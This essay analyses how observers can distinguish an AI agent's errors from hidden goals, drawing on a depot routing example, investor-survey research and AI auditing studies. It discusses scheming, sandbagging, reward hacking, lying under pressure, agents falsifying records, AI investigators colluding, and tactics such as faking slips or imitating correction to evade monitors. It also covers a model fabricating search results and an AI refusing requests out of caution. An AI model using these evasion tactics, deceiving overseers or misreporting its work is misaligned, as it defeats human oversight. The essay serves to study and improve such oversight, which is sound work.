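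Observers usually can't replay an incident they learn about from public reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects such reports, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing its own aim, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The researchers told their automatic classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they add that this explanation will become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at complex tasks. An observer who keeps the same default as models improve will mistake more and more deliberate actions for errors.

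### Motives unlike human ones

A language model may have motives that human investigators would not think to test for. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fake search results that defamed Anthropic, it made up different results and reported those. Anthropic's investigation concluded that the model had taken the fake results for an attempt to hijack it with planted text, which its training had taught it to ignore. Its response had looked like a lie to protect the company. Singh and Kroiz traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a wish to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up and attributed to it. Other models they tested did not behave this way.

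A model may also have no single motive. One part of it can drive an act while another part represents the act as wrong, and a belief present at one point in a text may be absent a few words later. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* tries to avoid this difficulty by counting as a motive any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. By this definition, laziness is a motive in Kimi's case whether or not the model has any experience of being lazy.

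That works for predicting behaviour, but the definition of misalignment also requires that the model knew it was going against the user. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes talked itself into believing it might have succeeded, using rough calculations biased towards the answer it needed. When models misreported their work, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done." The investigators could not tell how much of this was intentional and how much was a habit that happened to produce misleading reports.

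## Fifth test: what did the agent know, and does it correct itself?

An observer who knows what an agent believes has fewer possible goals to consider. Suppose the depot learns that the routing agent expected the 40-minute road to take only 25 minutes. The trip then fits a desire for speed, and the depot doesn't need to suppose that the agent dislikes left turns. If the agent correctly expected 40 minutes and knew that the other road took 30, it probably wanted something besides speed. The observer can also watch what the agent does when its beliefs change. An agent that learns it has made an error should stop making it, whereas an agent that got what it wanted has no reason to change.

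### Asking investors what they expect

The price of the $100 stock could not show whether investors overestimated the chance of a slump or valued money more during one, but asking them how likely a slump is might. If they say 57% when the chance is really 50%, pessimism explains the price. If they say 50%, the price must reflect how much they want money in a slump.

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares six surveys of investors, finance chiefs, newsletters and consumers from 1963 to 2011. In models with rational investors, share prices are high relative to dividends when investors are content with low returns, so investors should expect low returns at those times. The survey respondents instead expected high returns. Greenwood and Shleifer estimate that in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, investors polled by Gallup expected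 the market to return 14.3% over the next year, compared with only 3.9% in February 2009, after prices had collapsed.

Investors seemed to expect recent returns to continue. A 20% rise in the market over the past year was associated with an increase of about 1.8 percentage points in the return they expected over the next year. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* reports a negative but not statistically significant correlation between the Gallup answers and the market's actual return over the next 12 months. But after high returns, investors tended to expect too much. People also acted on their answers, putting more money into mutual funds when they expected higher returns.

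From 1998 to 2000, Gallup also asked investors for the minimum return they would accept, which comes close to asking about beliefs and preferences separately. The minimum averaged 1.74 points less than the expected return, but the two had a correlation of 0.87. The same recent gains may have influenced both what investors expected and what they thought they should demand, so asking people what they want does not necessarily measure it independently of what they believe.

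### Answers that may include a dislike of risk

Cochrane has suggested that people may give extra weight to the outcomes they fear when they report their expectations. Investors who know that the chance of a slump is 50%, but value a dollar more in a slump, would then answer as if the chance were 57%. They would report an expected payoff from the $100 stock of 43% × $140 + 57% × $84, or about $108. That is a return of 8%, although they really expect 12%.

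The bond in that example also returns 8%, because when investors weight every outcome by both its probability and the value of a dollar in it, any asset they trade freely has the same expected return as a safe one. *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?* (Adam, Matveev and Nagel, 2021) used this equality to test the objection. The stock returns people said they expected exceeded the yield on US government bonds by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the survey and the period. This gap rules out fully risk-adjusted answers, even if investors have different preferences and mistaken beliefs.

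People might still adjust their answers partway, but then the answers should be too pessimistic on average. Adam and colleagues found that the answers were about right on average, and too optimistic roughly as often as too pessimistic. They accept that weights chosen freely for each date could explain any answers. But those weights would also have to make sense as preferences and fit stock prices, which limits the choice much more than the survey answers do.

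### Using forecast errors to separate error from risk

*How (in)efficient is the stock market?* (Li, 2018) studied 195 anomalies, which are patterns in stock returns that the standard model of risk does not explain. Li compared analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings with the earnings later reported, estimated how much of each anomaly's return came from the analysts' errors, and attributed the rest to risk. On average, errors accounted for 17.5% of the return. They explained almost all of the return from momentum, the tendency of stocks that have risen to keep rising, but almost none of the extra return on stocks that are cheap relative to measures such as book value.

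This method does not require specifying what investors want, but it assumes that they believe what analysts write. It also counts everything left over as risk. If investors misjudge something other than earnings, or if an anomaly was a fluke in the data, Li's calculation would count the result as a preference. The depot would make a similar mistake if it found the agent's travel-time estimates correct and concluded that the agent dislikes left turns, when the agent had stopped its search too early.

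The timing of returns provides some evidence that errors play a larger part. In *Anomalies and News*, Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff (2015) found that the returns on 97 anomalies were seven times higher on days when companies announced their earnings. Analysts' forecasts were too low for the stocks that an investor following the anomalies would buy and too high for the ones that investor would sell. If investors shared those mistaken forecasts, prices would jump when the announcements corrected them.

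### What happens when an anomaly becomes public

A mispricing should shrink once traders learn about it, because they can profit by trading against it, but a risk premium should survive, because investors who dislike the risk will still dislike it after reading about it. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), tested this on 97 variables that academic papers had used to predict stock returns. They typically bought the fifth of stocks for which a variable predicted the highest returns and sold short the fifth for which it predicted the lowest.

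McLean and Pontiff also had to consider overfitting, which results from the data-dredging that worried Fama. Variables that predicted past returns only by luck should stop working as soon as the original data end, even before publication. They therefore looked separately at the period between the end of each study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months.

| Explanation of the original returns | After the study's data end, before publication | After publication |
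|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Disappear | Remain absent |
| Risk premium | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Error that traders learn about | Unchanged | Shrink or disappear |
| What happened, on average | 26% lower | 58% lower |

No single explanation accounts for the whole fall in returns. Overfitting can explain at most the 26% fall before publication, part of which may be due to traders who probably read drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining fall, at least 32 percentage points, to traders learning from the published papers. Cheaper trading might have shrunk the anomalies over the same years anyway, but when McLean and Pontiff compared each anomaly with the others in the same month, returns after publication were still 53% lower than in the original data. Trading in the affected stocks also increased after publication, as did short selling of the stocks that the papers predicted would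 do badly.

The remaining 42% of the original return could be a risk premium or the result of an error that is too expensive to correct. Returns after publication were higher for anomalies concentrated in stocks that are hard to trade or whose prices often move independently of the market, as one would expect if costs kept traders from correcting errors. So an observer should not conclude that a pattern reflects a preference just because it persists after everyone knows about it.

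A shrinking return also doesn't prove that the earlier investors made an error. Suppose a stock earned a high return because the few people who had heard of it disliked its risk. A published paper might attract investors who don't mind that risk, and their buying would raise the price and lower the return. The price would then reflect different people's preferences, without anyone having corrected a mistake. Researchers can study correction more directly by asking the same person to choose again, because no new people with different preferences are involved.

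### Letting people take back a choice

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One rule was that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should get A over C. About 85% accepted each rule. The participants then chose between lotteries, and often broke the rules they had accepted. Those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not.

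The researchers then showed participants each conflict and let them change the rule, their choices, both or neither. In 47% of 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped the rule and kept their choices. In 37% they left the conflict as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would change it after understanding how it conflicts with the rule, so they count the choices changed in the 47% as mistakes.

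Participants might have changed their choices because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule, such as one that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% accepted these rules. When those participants' choices conflicted with a reversed rule, they changed the choices to fit 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. A wish to please the researchers therefore explains some of the revisions, but probably not most.

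The evidence was weaker in an online study of 500 people, which tested a more complicated rule about mixing lotteries. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether it was the sensible rule or the reversed one. Many may not have understood what they were correcting. Tiredness may matter too, since participants in the laboratory left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance.

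Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) cast more doubt on the result in *Reconsidering mistakes*, where they reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people regarded violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, and suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated ones even when someone points them out.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the reversed rules, which might have made the sensible ones look more attractive by comparison. They also let people revise all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning the person kept the choice and ended up rejecting the rule.

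One of their lotteries shows why someone might do that. Both options offer a 20% chance of €30, but the better one offers a 42% chance of €9 and the other only 38%. There is also a 20% chance of a draw that pays €30 on the worse option and nothing on the better one. A person who would bitterly regret missing the €30 might sensibly choose the worse option, and an observer who counts only money can mistake this wish to avoid regret for an error. Herweg and colleagues deliberately used lotteries that give people reasons like this to choose the worse option, so their 70% does not apply to violations in general.

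### Correction and the wish to please

Suppose the depot still puts the chance of an error at 60% and points out the 30-minute road to the routing agent. It expects the agent to switch roads 95% of the time if the agent made an error, but only 20% of the time if the agent has a hidden goal or the depot misjudged the roads. If the agent switches, the probability of an error rises to 88%.

Now suppose the agent tends to go along with people's suggestions and would switch 80% of the time even if the longer road served its goal better. The same switch then raises the probability of an error only from 60% to 64%. Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. A model that apologises and reverses a decision may therefore be recognising an error or giving up a good decision to please the user.

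### What a model believes and what it says

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is mistaken or dishonest. The researchers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to make a false statement. They then ask about the same fact in neutral settings and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, and a false statement that matches it as inaccurate but honest.

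Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and many leading models often lied under pressure. A test that checked only whether statements were true would not have distinguished accuracy from honesty. However, MASK uses a model's answer to a neutral prompt as evidence of its belief, so if the model tells the same lie with and without pressure, MASK will count the lie as an honest mistake. It is also debatable whether a model is lying in the ordinary sense if it makes a false statement because it was instructed to play a part.

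*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) draws a related distinction between two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. One has learned a different idea of beauty, so it plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons and readily explains why. The other understands what its owner wants but would rather save effort. It plants native flowers when the owner visits, then gradually replaces them with grass.

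Young defines the difference using mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In the confused gardener, the agent's goal reveals little about the goal its owner intended, but its behaviour reveals its own goal whether or not anyone is watching. In the deceptive gardener, behaviour reveals much less about the agent's goal when someone is watching. If *A* is the agent's goal and *B* its behaviour, deception means that

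*I*(*A*; *B* | watched) ≪ *I*(*A*; *B* | unwatched).

Suppose the depot thinks the routing agent is equally likely to want speed or to want to avoid left turns. If the two kinds of agent take different roads when nobody is watching, one unwatched trip reveals one bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If both take the faster road when the depot is watching, a watched trip reveals nothing about the goal.

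Neither gardener has made an error in the sense used here, because both serve their own goals well. Young's "confusion" describes an agent with the wrong goal, not one that pursues its goal badly. Mutual information would not reveal whether an agent pursues its goal badly anyway, because an agent that always does what it least wants reveals its goal as fully as one that always does what it most wants, provided the observer knows which kind of agent it is.

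Young acknowledges that nobody can directly measure an AI system's goal, and proposes a simple experiment in which researchers would infer it from what the agent does when it thinks nobody is checking. That seems reasonable for an agent whose designers built in a reward for secretly collecting certain items. In general, though, researchers would have to assume that the agent pursues its goal competently when unwatched, which is part of what the observer wants to find out.

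### Models' reports about themselves

Researchers can also ask models what they are like. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

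Across 15 versions of the models, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. They rated themselves without seeing any examples of their own behaviour, so their reports contained information. But the reports were least reliable after retraining, when an observer would most want to trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers had an average measured harmfulness of 0.71 and rated themselves 0.62. After retraining, they rated themselves only 0.14, while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. The largest model had mostly recovered, and the gap came mainly from the two smaller ones. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had worked much better than it had.

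A high correlation also doesn't prove that the models were examining themselves. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil only because that is the wrong answer. The models trained on insecure code are a useful check, since nobody had taught them to answer questions incorrectly. They also rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did, though the effect was smaller. Vaugrante and colleagues measured harmfulness by the worst of ten responses to each prompt, so a model could score badly and still behave well most of the time.

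### Audits for hidden goals

Researchers have built models that hide their goals to test whether investigators can discover them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading system, and not to admit this. Three of four teams of investigators found the hidden objective. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

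Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an auditing game in which investigators had to find models that deliberately underperformed. Investigators who could observe only the models' answers could not reliably tell which models were doing this. This case is especially awkward because the hidden goal is to appear to make errors.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so for *AuditBench* Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

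| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues a text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User simulation | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model has to continue an answer that the investigator has started | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Researchers push the model's internal activity towards patterns linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

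Text completion, user simulation and prefilling were no better than ordinary chat unless another language model wrote many different prompts for them. User simulation exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator asked the model to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which suggested what to test next.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They taught each model its hidden behaviour through either documents describing it or examples of it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to stop it confessing. The average success rate was 51% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was only 22% for models that learned from examples and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage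 points.

Investigators sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the answer. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool found internal activity related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never tested for faked solutions. As with the measures of goal-directedness, the observer can find only the goals they think of.

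The scoring also makes these audits less informative about an unexplained act, because an investigator who makes nine false accusations and one correct guess gets full marks. The depot would need to know how often an investigator accuses an agent that made an error and has no hidden goal. Researchers also trained these behaviours into the models deliberately and narrowly, which may make the behaviours easier to find than goals that emerge by accident during ordinary training.

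### Written reasoning and internal measurements

A model's written reasoning does not always show what it believes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, an observer would have read a plausible argument for the answer without learning why the model chose it.

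Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when the task was too complex to complete without writing out the steps. If a routing agent has to compare roads in writing, a 12-minute penalty for left turns will probably appear in its calculations. If it can choose a road without writing out the comparison, its written explanation may leave the penalty out.

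Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal beliefs that its writing omits, such as Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken recognition that it was being tested, but they can also mislead. In AuditBench, models under honesty steering often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time pursuing the confessions. On models given the stronger training against confessing, tools that used internal activity lowered the investigator's success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

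These methods are most convincing when they agree but have different weaknesses. If the agent's written calculations contain a penalty for left turns, and suppressing the matching internal activity makes it take the shorter road, the depot has better evidence than either result alone. But the depot still does not know whether the penalty is a preference or a mistaken estimate of how long left turns take.

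### Does looking inside escape the impossibility results?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to an observer who knows only an agent's policy, so they don't cover evidence from the agent's internals. The routing agent that dislikes left turns and the one that wrongly thinks they are slow always take the same roads, but an observer who could read their programs might find that only the second adds the 12 minutes to its estimated travel time.

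To tell them apart this way, the observer has to know that a particular number in the program is an estimate of travel time. A label does not establish that, as with Alice's chance of winning at poker, so it would be better to see how the number changes with evidence. If the 12 minutes gradually disappear as the agent times its own trips, they were probably part of a belief. If they remain while its other estimates become more accurate, they are more likely to be a preference.

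That inference depends on the agent learning properly from evidence. An agent that ignores its own timings of left turns would keep a false belief indefinitely, and the observer would mistake that belief for a preference. An agent could also lose a preference during the same training that corrects its beliefs. In principle, some other account of how the agent learns would also fit all the internal evidence.

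Looking inside the agent therefore still requires assumptions, but it can replace a broad assumption with a narrower one that is easier to check. The depot no longer has to assume that the agent chooses roads well, only that one part of the agent stores travel times and updates them when it sees a clock. The depot can test this on roads without left turns, where it already knows the correct times.

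## When the agent is more capable than the observer

A dispatcher who sees a new driver take a 40-minute road instead of a 30-minute one has probably seen a mistake. If a superhuman routing agent does the same, the dispatcher is more likely to have missed something, because the agent knows more about the roads and the rest of the round. Superior ability also makes hidden goals harder to detect. An agent that understands how people recognise errors can make a deliberate act look like a mistake, and can respond to criticism as if it had made one.

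### What a correction shows

Suppose someone at the depot points out that the shorter road is open, and the driver or agent takes it on the next trip. To gauge how strong this evidence is, assume for illustration that an agent switches 90% of the time if it made an error, 20% if it has a hidden goal, and 10% if it was right about the longer road.

For a human driver, suppose the starting probabilities are 60% for an error, 10% for a hidden goal and 30% for the observer's mistake. Multiplying each by the chance of a switch under that explanation gives 0.54, 0.02 and 0.03, for a total of 0.59. The probability of an error rises to 0.54/0.59, or about 92%. For a superhuman agent, suppose the starting probabilities are 5%, 15% and 80%, in the same order. The same calculation raises the probability of an error to only 29%.

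| Explanation | Human driver, before | Human driver, after the switch | Superhuman agent, before | Superhuman agent, after the switch | Superhuman agent, if it would imitate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 60% | 92% | 5% | 29% | 17% |
| Hidden goal | 10% | 3% | 15% | 19% | 52% |
| Observer's mistake | 30% | 5% | 80% | 52% | 31% |

The switch is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it multiplies by nine the odds that the agent made a mistake rather than the observer. But for the superhuman agent those odds start at 1 to 16, so they rise only to 9 to 16.

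The last column assumes that an agent with a hidden goal would also switch 90% of the time, because it wants the depot to stop asking about its routes. The switch then can't help the depot tell an error from a hidden goal, so a hidden goal remains three times as likely as an error. The switch only makes it less likely that the observer is mistaken, and a hidden goal becomes the leading explanation at 52%.

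On these assumptions, the depot should be less suspicious of an agent that refuses to switch. A refusal would lower the chance of a hidden goal to 2% and raise the chance of an observer's mistake to 97%. This inference would hold only until the agent worked out how the depot was reasoning. It could then refuse occasionally to avoid suspicion.

An agent that only imitates a correction has to act against its own goal, and the depot could use this to test it. The agent that dislikes left turns treats the shorter road as taking 42 minutes and the longer one as taking 40, so by its own reckoning it gives up only two minutes by switching to the shorter road. The depot could ask it to take a road where it counts the left turns as an extra hour, and see whether it still complies. The depot could also check whether the agent returns to its old road when it believes nobody is watching.

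Paul Christiano accepts a general version of this problem in a 2022 post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He writes that above some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well is a way to keep their influence over the world. An observer could then learn little about a system's motives from its good behaviour in training.

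Models can also underperform on purpose. Christiano doubts that they will hide major abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to produce impressive results, and training would select against a system that held back. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would conceal most of what it can do, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would fake an occasional slip, since losing a few minutes on a four-hour round would hardly affect its training.

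### How likely is a superhuman agent to err?

The result for the superhuman agent depends heavily on the 5% starting probability of an error. If the depot instead started with 10% for an error, 15% for a hidden goal and 75% for its own mistake, the switch would make an error the leading explanation, at 46%, as long as a hidden-goal agent did not imitate correction. Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that the depot cannot get these starting probabilities from the agent's behaviour alone.

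Yudkowsky defends a strong presumption against error. According to his Arbital entry, an agent can be efficient in a domain only if it can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's and search at least as wide a range of strategies. In the discussion below the entry, he calls it extremely plausible that enough raw cognitive power would produce efficiency. He also finds the concept useful as a short reply to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish. If a person can think of a better plan in five minutes, the AI has presumably thought of it too.

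He does not extend this to every capable system. He writes that people have yet to see an agent whose strategies no human could improve on, except in very limited domains. He also concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

KataGo is far better than people at Go, yet a person who knows the ring trick can predict mistakes that KataGo can't. An agent can therefore be superhuman at a task and still be worse than humans at predicting some of its own errors. One reader tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The reader argued that a superintelligence is better than humans at every task, including predicting its own errors, so it could predict and correct any error that humans could predict. But the premise that it is better at every task is close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

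Christiano objected that people usually talk about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that he saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. In his view, that point matters mainly for whether humans can still do anything useful. As a first step, he was willing to assume only that a system is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

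The two standards can be far apart in route planning. Another reader of the Arbital entry guessed that when Google Maps seems to be doing something stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is. That is eight times the 5% in the example, even though Google Maps plans most journeys better than most drivers could.

The depot should therefore set a separate starting probability for each kind of situation the agent faces. KataGo's proven errors cluster around large rings of stones, so an observer who knows this should presume competence in most positions but expect blunders in positions with such rings. The routing agent may likewise perform almost faultlessly on ordinary days but poorly during a street carnival.

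Christiano's 2022 post adds a reason to think that observers can sometimes catch their own mistakes. He considers it unclear whether advanced AI systems will understand many things that people don't, since they might understand much the same things slightly better, or less well but with much faster thinking. He also argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. The depot might never have thought of sending the van down the longer road to leave it beside its next six stops, but once the agent explains this, anyone can add up the times and see that the round takes 240 minutes instead of 245. If the agent can't give a reason that passes such a check, the observer is less likely to be the one who is mistaken.

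### Errors that nobody would notice

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post on an online forum, argues that errors should persist at any level of ability, because people and machines gain practical skill mostly by trying things and failing. An AI that attempts something radically new has no earlier attempts to learn from, so it will get some things wrong.

A commenter replied that mistakes would almost completely disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because an AI could test its plans in simulations. A simulated gas may have millions of moving parts, but they all obey the same few rules, so the AI needs relatively little data to get those rules right. It could then simulate molecules, cells, people and eventually the world. The commenter allowed one exception, since an AI can't simulate a still smarter AI without building it. The proposal works only if the simulation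 has the right rules and the AI has enough computing power to run it. Either condition could fail in exactly the new situations that worry the post's writer.

The writer doubts that people could recognise the agent's errors, even if it still made some. Another commenter mentioned that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, which did not reduce humanity's advantage over chimpanzees. No chimpanzee could have found the error. Another comment predicts that people, and later AI systems, will keep fixing the failures they can foresee, until the only kinds left are those that people can't anticipate or fix.

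A superhuman agent can make a fair number of errors even when nearly all the acts that look like errors are sound. Suppose, leaving hidden goals aside, that the agent makes errors on 100 of 10,000 trips and the depot notices 5 of them. The depot also wrongly complains about 99 of the other 9,900 trips, or 1%. Only 5 of its 104 complaints, about 5%, are correct, and it misses 95 errors. Yudkowsky's presumption is a good guide to the complaints in this example, but it does not show that the agent is free of errors.

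According to the post, an AI might also become reluctant to carry out some requests because it knows it could do great damage by accident. People who did not understand the danger could easily mistake this caution for incompetence or a hidden goal.

An agent does not have to be superintelligent for this problem to arise. A chess program already poses it for most observers, though only at chess. The problem therefore remains even if some writers are right to reject the idea of an agent that outclasses people at everything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, describes superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent. It predicts that people and organisations will stay in control, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

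### The cost of a wrong presumption

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared observers who inferred a person's goals using a correct model of the person's systematic biases with observers who assumed the person was rational apart from random slips. The second group did much worse, and sometimes worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour and kept their starting beliefs.

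More surprisingly, they found that an irrational person whose biases the observer understands can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. Suppose the depot knows that its agent counts the left turns on the 30-minute road as either 12 or 20 extra minutes, but not which. A perfect agent takes the 40-minute road in both cases, so the depot can't learn the penalty from its choice. Now suppose the agent normally takes the 30-minute road and switches only if it expects to save at least 5 minutes, counting the penalty. Switching saves 2 minutes if the penalty is 12, so the agent stays, and 10 minutes if the penalty is 20, so it switches. If the depot knows about this reluctance to switch, it can work out the penalty from the road the agent takes.

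An observer who didn't know about this reluctance would see the agent stay on the shorter road and wrongly conclude that it counts the turns as less than 10 minutes. So a depot that doesn't know how its agent tends to err should treat a single odd trip as weak evidence about the agent's goals.

There is some evidence that the right presumption changes as models improve. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, was strategic in the leading models but not in weaker ones. An observer who learned from the weaker models to treat reward hacking as a crude habit would misjudge the stronger ones.

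### How far model forensics can go

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that model forensics should still work on powerful AI systems short of superintelligence, because a weaker investigator can gather substantial evidence about a stronger agent by watching it in many counterfactual situations. The depot can remove the left turns from a map and see what the agent does, even if the agent is better at planning routes.

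The post also argues that forensics matters most for early powerful systems. If investigators can show that such a system is knowingly working against its developers, the evidence may persuade people to spend more on safety before more dangerous systems arrive.

Several obstacles to telling errors from hidden goals grow with the agent's ability. One is that a competent model with a hidden goal is likely to act where an innocent explanation is also available. Suppose an investigator starts with a 2% probability that a model has a hidden goal. If each suspicious incident is twice as likely with a hidden goal as without one, six independent incidents are enough to make a hidden goal more likely than not. If each is only 1.1 times as likely, it takes 41. If an innocent model would produce the same incidents equally often, the probability stays at 2% however many there are.

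The low starting probability is an obstacle, although the post considers it reasonable. The post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, after a tool had been corrupted, Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only that tool, and stopped doing so when researchers explained what to do if the tool failed. Sensational stories about AI have also made people slower to believe a true one. But the ten cases all involve models that investigators were able to understand, so they are weak evidence of how often a much more capable agent's worrying behaviour would have a benign explanation.

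Investigators may also lose the written reasoning they use to decide what to test. According to the post, even a system that could perfectly answer any yes-or-no question about the model would not be enough, because someone would still have to think of the right question.

When no single record makes a behaviour clear, the post recommends looking for patterns across many records. Investigators can check whether a model misbehaves more when the task is harder, when nobody is watching or when it stands to gain. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to stop it. But most of the cheating disappeared when the model was playing against a human, which suggests that it cared about who would be affected.

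All these comparisons require the agent to behave differently when the circumstances change. A superintelligence that recognised every test could behave the same way in all of them, and the investigator would learn only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

### Could AI investigators help?

Human investigators already depend on AI, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows. Three people spent six days studying the July incident at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They also had to allow for tampering, because agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although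 only on a small scale.

A forum thread about the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes a footnote about one of the AI analysts. The analyst had summarised a case in which an agent submitted a malicious change with an innocuous description, but had not made clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI analyst review the case, and this analyst suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying. METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had played down the deception on purpose.

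This leaves METR with the same problem it was trying to solve, because its AI analysts may have made errors or favoured other AI agents. Several readers were troubled that METR relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One warned that the approach would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together.

To trust an AI investigator, people would need to know whether its goal is to find the truth even when the truth would harm a similar system, its developer or itself. They can begin by testing it on cases with known answers. The models built by Sheshadri and colleagues suit this purpose because the researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. But an investigator with a hidden goal could be honest whenever it suspected a test, so a good score would be weaker evidence of its goal the more capable it was.

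Using several investigators helps only if they don't share the same bias. If two investigators each independently miss 30% of hidden goals, only 9% will be missed by both. If they miss the same 30% because both sympathise with the agent, the second adds nothing. This is a reason to use models from different companies, as one reader suggested, though similar training could give those models similar biases.

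People can also ask an investigator for evidence they can check themselves. If it reports that an agent falsified a file, a person can open the file. A report that the agent did nothing wrong is much harder to check, because the person would have to search everything the investigator searched. A biased investigator is therefore more dangerous when it clears an agent than when it accuses one. People should spend more of their own time on the cases it dismisses.

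METR has also called for outside scrutiny. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work. They have less reason to protect the company, but if they rely on the same AI analysts, they will miss the same things.

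### Acting before the answer is known

The depot has to decide what to do with the agent while all of this remains unsettled. Suppose a precaution, such as having a person approve unusual routes, costs 1, and ignoring a hidden goal costs 50. If *p* is the probability of a hidden goal, ignoring it has an expected cost of 50*p*, so the precaution pays when

50*p* > 1, or *p* > 2%.

(Counting the cost only when the precaution turns out to be needless moves the threshold to 1 in 51, which is almost the same.)

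The chance that the superhuman agent has a hidden goal is well above this threshold, whether we put it at 15%, 19% or 52%. With these costs, the depot can act without settling the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. But the chance for the human driver is also above the threshold, at 3% even after the driver accepts the correction. If the depot applied this rule to every odd trip, it would take precautions against almost everyone.

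The rule also assumes that the precaution works. If a superhuman agent could get round it nine times out of ten, the precaution would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, and the threshold would rise to 20%. The depot should then take the precaution at 52% but not at 19%, so its decision would depend on whether the agent was likely to imitate correction.

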